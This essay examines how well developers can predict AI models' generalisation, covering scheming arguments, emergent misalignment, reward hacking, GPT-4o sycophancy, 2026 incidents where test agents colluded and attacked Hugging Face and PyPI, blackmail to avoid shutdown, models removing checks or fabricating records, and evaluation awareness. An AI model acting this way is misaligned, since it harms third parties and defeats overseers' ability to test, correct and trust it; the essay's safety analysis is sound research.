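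Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power later for other ends. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly any goal would give it a reason to behave well for now, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so Carlsmith argued that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

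Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered him in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning, using a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network trained on 992 problems, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways of assigning answers to all the problems fit the training data perfectly. Practically all of them are wrong on nearly every other problem. Counting would therefore predict that the network learns nothing useful, yet it learns to handle new sums.

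Neural networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such models by rewarding a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The models were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training produced a model that scored 98.5 per cent on new data, and the bad models' weights were often close to that model's weights.

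Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the idea that one should treat outcomes as equally likely if one has no reason to favour any of them. Its answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a 50 per cent chance.

They are right about the version of the argument that only counts rules. The chance that training produces a given kind of rule is the number of rules of that kind multiplied by the average chance of reaching each one. If there were a million unintended rules and each were a billionth as likely as the intended one, together they would be a thousandth as likely. Similarly, in CoinRun, an enormous number of strange rules fit a training set with 2 per cent of the coins moved, but the agents mostly learned to get the coin.

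But the addition example does not show that models will generalise as their developers intend. The new sums came from the same range of problems as the training sums, and the CoinRun agent also coped with unfamiliar levels as long as the coin was on the right. Belrose and Pope also cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on test data that look fairly different. However, D'Amour and colleagues found stress tests on which equally accurate models performed differently. Critics of the essay add that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding techniques to make them do so, and that nobody has yet had the same practice at preventing scheming.

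Carlsmith prefers a looser version of his argument. He thinks there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". It seems a fair reason to investigate scheming, but it is weak support for an estimate of how likely scheming is, because we can't infer how often training would produce a schemer from the number of possible schemers.

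Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that an AI has a definite inner goal. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. They think the question has no precise answer where nearly all the dots are flies, and that training only needs to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. That view is sensible for a frog in a pond but less reassuring if the frog might end up among black beads, and a developer still has to know which situations are likely.

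### What tips a model towards one rule

When two rules fit the data equally well, the inductive bias of the network and its training method determines which one the model learns. Inductive bias is the tendency to arrive at one kind of rule sooner than another. Langosco and colleagues expect a model to learn a substitute goal when the substitute is simpler than the intended goal or can be achieved more often, as collecting keys can compared with opening chests. This is useful guidance, but nobody can yet use it to predict what a particular model will do.

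Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They also found that some features mattered more than others (crosses most, black least), so whether colour or shape matters more may depend on which colours and shapes the experimenter chooses.

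Brown and Young's study is the more systematic of the two. They trained 108 agents, most of them on one target object and then another, and tested each in 276 situations containing pairs of objects it had not faced together in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent: a single score for each object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs. An agent that had first learned to seek one object kept some tendency towards its features after training on another, and reversing the order of two targets that shared a feature could change the outcome substantially. Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, with strong accuracy even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. But these agents are small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and no one has a comparable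 formula for a frontier model.

### Learning a character from text

Before fine-tuning, a language model has already learned to predict an enormous body of human writing, so it starts with far more prior learning than a maze agent. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this earlier training largely determines how the model generalises. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they credit the idea to earlier writers.

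On this account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate a huge range of characters, real and fictional, because predicting a novel or an online discussion requires predicting what different people would write. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. On this view, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so to guess how training on a certain answer will generalise, one should ask what sort of person would give that answer.

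This helps explain some puzzling results. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Someone who used those names probably lived then, and the model seems to have learned to answer like such a person rather than just to use the names. Marks and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code leads to much wider misbehaviour. They note that the wider misbehaviour does not appear if the user in each training example asks for insecure code, because writing it on request does not suggest malice.

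There is also evidence from inside the models. Interpretability researchers have found that the activity patterns that accompany flattery or sarcasm in human characters also appear when the Assistant flatters or is sarcastic, and that artificially adding those patterns produces the behaviour. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pretraining may simply be the easiest to find.

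If the account is right, intended behaviour is more likely than a count of rules would suggest. A model would be drawing on characters from human writing rather than choosing among all the functions that fit its training, most of which do not resemble any person. Human writing contains many people who are helpful and honest from one conversation to the next. Bad behaviour would also tend to have recognisable causes, such as ambition or resentment, which researchers could look for. This is still only a tendency, because human writing also contains people who behave well until they have an opportunity to behave badly.

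Marks and colleagues discuss several ways in which the account could fail or turn out badly:

- **Bad role models.** The Assistant is an AI, and many AIs in fiction are villains. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.
- **More reinforcement learning.** Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without seeing a single human game. Training can therefore create goal-directed behaviour with no human character behind it, and heavier reinforcement learning gives it more opportunity to do so. The three researchers had not noticed the account getting weaker during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, but they describe that as an impression.
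- **Unfamiliar work.** Few characters in human writing run hundreds of factories at once or read raw data from industrial sensors, so there may be no suitable character to draw on.
- **Switching between characters.** Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice except when someone asks about the Olympics, and then answer as Bob. The system as a whole would deceive people although neither character ever lied, and an inspector who looked for a dishonest character would find none.

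The account also suggests a remedy, adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training text. Li and colleagues' documents substantially reduced harmful behaviour in tests of models acting on their own. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and independent work, models scored much the same whether the documents were about good AIs or bad ones. OpenAI calls these results early, and the two groups used different documents and tests, so their findings don't flatly contradict each other. But if later training can remove a character that developers deliberately put in, they can't assume that a good character will survive it.

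## How well have developers predicted what their models would do?

Experiments on maze agents and specially built language models show that training can have surprising results, but they don't show how often frontier developers are surprised. These developers can predict a model's average pretraining error very closely before they train it, but they have been much worse at predicting particular kinds of behaviour. They are fairly good at removing a fault once they know about it, which is useful but different from predicting it.

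### What scaling laws predict

As developers add weights and training text, the pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, since nobody could predict every word of a text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms are 0.084 and 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Doubling the number of weights would reduce the 0.084 term by about a fifth.

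OpenAI used a similar curve to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's results on part of a programming test. But OpenAI acknowledged in the model's technical report that some abilities were still hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

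### From average loss to particular behaviour

A developer can predict the average loss to three decimal places and still miss a large change in how a model handles something rare. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a certain kind of passage, and the probability the model gives to the right token there drops from 90 to 10 per cent. The loss on those tokens rises by about 2.2, but the average over all tokens rises by about 0.0000022.

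Small changes in loss can also produce large changes in a model's abilities. If a task requires 100 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the task in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per token, it succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts, but the loss on those tokens falls by only about 0.009, which is hard to notice.

The formula also covers only pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model afterwards, and a few thousand examples at that stage can change its behaviour in ways they can't predict from the pretraining loss.

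### Narrow training, broad effects

Emergent misalignment is probably the best-known example. In the 2025 paper that named it, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers had picked questions that brought the effect out, so the 20 per cent figure is not a rate for ordinary conversation.

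*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Experts surveyed before publication failed to predict the result. The survey is unusually good evidence that they didn't foresee it, because people often claim afterwards that they knew all along.

Few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but they do train models on tasks with faulty scoring. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what that can lead to. It concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. The researchers taught a pretrained model about such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks that were vulnerable to them.

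The researchers expected the model to learn to cheat, and it did. They were surprised that it also pretended to share its developer's aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage software, including the code for the study itself. Further training on chat-like requests made it behave well in chat-like tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the problem was solved. But the model still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

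One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. According to The Decoder, a news site, this greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating made it much worse. This fits Marks and colleagues' explanation of why insecure code written on request does no wider harm. Like writing insecure code on request, cheating with permission does not suggest a dishonest character, whereas cheating against a clear instruction does. Researchers had learned enough from one surprise to find a remedy for another, but before these results a sensible developer might well have written the strict warning.

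### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulses.

OpenAI had expected an improvement. The model did well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked helpful, had probably combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

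Researchers had known for years that training a model on people's approval can make it flatter them. OpenAI therefore had good reason to look for sycophancy, but had not foreseen how much the combined changes would cause. Measuring it before release would probably have prevented the episode.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model it never intended to release could hack. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, which are copies of a model that work by themselves using software tools. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and each other.

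The agents did not stay isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents gained control of parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had done it.

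Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents still tried to pass, and wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

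Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon took part.

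Such behaviour in the incident would be hard to predict from a small test for two reasons. First, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a rare act is much more likely to appear in that many runs. An act that happens once in 10,000 runs has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 100 runs, but about a 95 per cent chance of appearing in 30,000. Second, the agents affected each other. A single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 were using it within hours, so one unusual act changed the situation for the others. Testing one agent alone could not have shown how it would respond to hundreds of others asking for help.

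Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but they had only six days at its offices. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's separate account.

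OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in.

### Bad luck, bad set-ups or unpredictable models?

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that it is evidence that the models are unpredictable. On this view, OpenAI rewarded its models for breaking rules, put them in a badly secured test with impossible tasks, and ignored the warnings, so good behavior would have been more surprising than what happened.

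OpenAI's own evidence supports much of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site gave it no way to do so. It took control of the computer to make the change and was rewarded for it. OpenAI searched the records of one training run and found that this sort of unauthorised probing became more common as training went on, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents. Anthropic's study had shown eight months earlier that rewarding cheating can lead to worse behaviour.

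OpenAI also missed or failed to act on warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By mid-May, agents were leaving each other notes, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. In late June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the Hugging Face attack began within days.

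Anthropic later used a simplified simulation of the attack to test its link with cheating. None of its eight ordinary models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that the training made a large difference, though it was only one simulation and the hacking was much easier than in the real attack. Deployment also matters. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely.

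So the critic is largely right about the cause of the break-in. But OpenAI worked this out by searching millions of records after the event, when it knew what to look for. An outcome that somebody could have predicted can still do harm if nobody did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask, after incidents like this, whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs or emerged unexpectedly. OpenAI's evidence points towards training for the Hugging Face attack, but some incidents at Anthropic are harder to explain that way.

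Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests in 2026. The models were told that the test environment, built by Anthropic's testing partner, had no internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public site where most Python programmers get their packages, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning.

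In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up, describing the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to think that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had instead concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Its researchers had gone back to points in the model's transcript, edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, and run the model again. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

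Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single cause. Milder examples of the same biased reasoning had appeared in training. If rewards had been reinforcing this reasoning, one would expect the examples to become more common as training continued, but they did not.

Anthropic did not find the problem even when it compared two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One had been trained with extra tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting round it. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake. Anthropic later built a simulated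 hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

These figures may be too high for ordinary situations, since an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also thinks the incidents are unlikely to recur in normal use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Still, Mythos 5 is better evidence of unpredictability than the Hugging Face attack, because Anthropic was looking for misalignment and had the right comparison, but could not tell that the difference would matter.

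Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had announced its plan to prevent another break-in only a month before, and may have trained the model before those changes took effect. The decision suggests that OpenAI had expected a better result, and that it found the problem through testing before release, which it had not done with the GPT-4o update.

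### Repairing known faults

Developers have a better record with faults they can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix such faults themselves. It covered ten common faults, including deception, flattery, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model (2 to 7 billion weights) that had the fault.

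The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and saw how the model scored on three to five tests of the fault. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They never saw the questions in those tests and did not know that there was another, hidden test. For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the known tests also improved the model's result on the hidden one. The methods that the researchers selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

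Anthropic says that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect score, while human researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 per cent. Earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used a similar automated system to reduce flattery, political bias and one kind of safeguard evasion.

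In all ten cases, training against a fault also reduced it on hidden tests, in situations the training had not targeted, so this was more than coaching a model for an exam. Agents that worked with just one test did not find methods that carried over to others. Variety therefore seems to have been important, as it was when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun.

The repairs may have had side effects. The models' scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by around 10 points in half of them. Chen and colleagues note that each fall was within the margin of error, but ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. As they acknowledge, an automated researcher cannot work on a new fault until there is a way to measure it. Anthropic had no such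 test for Mythos 5, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

### The argument from the good record

People use frontier models millions of times a day, and most of them get roughly what the developer intended. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made the fullest argument from this kind of track record in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Despite the title, he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable.

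Leike expected models to behave worse than they did. The first models to get a lot of reinforcement learning lied, cheated on tests and, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Early in 2025 he was nervous enough about this to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Developers then used even more reinforcement learning, and behaviour improved. Anthropic measures this with an auditing agent that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, while another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, behaved better than Sonnet 4.5, from September, which behaved much better than the models from May. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time.

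Leike was most impressed by how little it took to reduce one family of serious misbehaviour, which included the blackmail, to almost nothing: some example answers, some reinforcement learning tasks and some training data for the reward model. He thinks that only a small part of the improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested. Anthropic also reports that it eventually chose training examples in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, which is quite unlike the test. A model that improves on the test after training of that kind is less likely to have learned only how to pass it, and the improvement is more likely to extend to other situations.

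Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger agrees about current language models, calling most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written a little earlier. But he worries that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which people can still read what a model has done and judge whether it was acceptable. When models misbehave, they usually do so openly, and their written reasoning often shows why. A developer can therefore find the fault, change the training and check the result.

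Hubinger expects this to get harder because more capable models may do work too complicated for people to check and may be better at hiding bad motives. He is still most concerned about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit, because acquiring money and influence helps with almost any task of that kind and because developers have done so little of this training. In early 2024 he put the chance that it would cause a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 per cent. He has become less worried about pretraining and has lowered his estimate of that risk from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent, which shows, as Leike's memo does, that pessimists' predictions can also be wrong.

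Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their titles suggest. Leike accepts that alignment is still "on easy mode" and that nobody has solved the problem for models whose work people cannot understand. But he thinks developers only need to build a model that they can trust and that is as good as people at alignment research, and then let it do the rest. The ten repaired faults are some evidence for that plan. Hubinger supports the plan too, but points out that developers would first have to align the automated researcher, perhaps before they had solved the problems they wanted it to work on.

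Both wrote before the break-ins of 2026, which make Leike's trend look less dependable but do not reverse it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) had already concluded that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Mythos 5 was then a step backwards that Anthropic did not notice in time, though later models did better. Results also depend on the test. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it reported that the model took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7. But in the simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built after the incidents, Opus 4.8 did severe harm in 39 per cent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22 per cent. Anthropic warns against ranking models by such figures, and Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in a different simulation, which tested whether models would try to break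 out of a restricted environment.

Leike's evidence is good reason to expect that training will usually move behaviour in the direction developers want. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular model is fit for release, because a general trend can hold while an individual case goes badly wrong. Hubinger wants researchers to get much better at predicting from the training alone how a model will generalise, so that they can trust a model even when they cannot check its behaviour. For now, developers mostly find out how a model generalises by training it and testing it.

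## How much can testing show?

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 tests and it passes all of them. Its true failure rate may be zero, or low enough that none of the 10,000 tests produced a failure. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with this result.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a single use. If the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use, the model passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly ask for 95 per cent confidence, so they look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

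(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests would be more than 95 per cent.

For 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which would be excellent for a spelling checker. But if people use the model a billion times a day (an illustrative figure), the result is compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day. The real number may be far smaller, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

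The limit also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the limit would then be nearer 3 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give one failure in a million demands as an example of the maximum failure rate that assurance has to justify. By the rule of three, justifying that rate through testing takes three million tests without a failure. They think testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks.

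### 342,000 years

Engineers count hours instead of uses when a system runs continuously, and driverless-car companies count miles. Aviation's usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for ten thousand units running at once.

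Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot support such claims for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers the stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 units the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

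Testers can also fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.08 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

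Testing and repair improve reliability more and more slowly, because common faults tend to appear first and the ones that remain are rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so only a long run without failures can show that the repaired program is as good as the old one. This is a problem for AI developers, who often repair a model by training it further. The training changes the model's weights, which may change its behaviour on tests it has already passed.

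Littlewood and Strigini also argue that after t hours without a failure, someone with no other information should think it as likely as not that the next t hours will be free of failures. Such a person would need a billion failure-free hours of testing to claim an even chance of a billion more. An engineer who tests a system for a thousand hours and claims an even chance of a million hours without failure must have believed practically the same thing before the test began.

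Such a belief could come from the developer's record, but a good record gives it only limited support. If n earlier products have all met the standard and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models that met the standard, the eleventh would have about an 8 per cent chance of falling short. This estimate also depends on the new model being like the old ones, which is doubtful when the developer has made it more capable.

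This view has support among safety engineers. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop likewise accepts that testing can put a bound on unsafe failures, but not one low enough for avionics.

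### Cheap tests, expensive marking

A language model can be tested much faster than an autopilot, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a conversation can be shorter than a flight. Butler and Finelli acknowledge how much faster testing can help. They calculate that an imaginary system that receives one input a month, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, would have an expected test time of 16 days instead of a million years. A large company can easily afford three million tests of a chatbot.

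Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Nobody can read three million answers closely, so developers use another model to judge them. If the judge detects only half of all failures, n tests with no detected failures allow a failure rate of up to 6/n instead of 3/n. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, a clean record provides no evidence about it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

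A model that passes a test once may still fail when given the same request again, because software picks the tokens partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests used no special wording to get round the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

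### Uses that the tests left out

The rule of three assumes that the tests are representative. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Suppose that a share q of real use is unlike anything in the tests. The 3/n limit still applies to the rest, but in the worst case the model fails every time in the unfamiliar share. The limit on the overall failure rate is then:

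(1 − q) × 3/n + q

With 10,000 clean tests and q at 1 per cent, the limit is about 1.03 per cent, some 34 times the original. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower it, since even a million would leave it just above 1 per cent.

The worst case is pessimistic, since models handle many unfamiliar uses well. If the model fails in only 5 per cent of them, the limit drops to 0.08 per cent. But to justify the 5 per cent figure, the developer must either test those uses or be able to predict how the model generalises. The developer also has to estimate q, and people use a more capable model in ways that nobody tried with the last one. Mythos 5 attacked real systems in a kind of situation that Anthropic had never tested.

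### People who look for failures

A malicious user searches for failures that ordinary users come across only by chance. Even an unskilled one can succeed by trying repeatedly, because the rule of three also works in reverse. If each attempt has a probability p of success, 3/p attempts, which a simple program can make, give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

Skilled attackers need fewer attempts because they learn from each refusal and change their approach. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse and share it. A model that fails on one ordinary request in ten million may therefore fail nearly every time for someone who knows that wording.

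Developers also search for these failures by red-teaming. OpenAI gives auditing agents a great deal of computing power to look for misbehaviour, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way, and made up records without telling the user. OpenAI can try to fix each fault the agents find, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply because the search isn't a random sample, and the result depends on how good the searchers were and how long they searched.

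### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may act differently as a result. Unlike a load test on a bridge, a test of a model may therefore not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model whether a given transcript came from a test. They tried several wordings of the question and used those that worked best for each model. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the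 newest model did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall.

These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activations instead of asking it whether a prompt is a test. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used these activations to distinguish test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it.

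Anthropic looks for signs that its models act on the awareness that they are being tested. In its audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness appears to have influenced a definite choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had reported that the effects on behaviour seemed modest for the earlier Opus 4.8.

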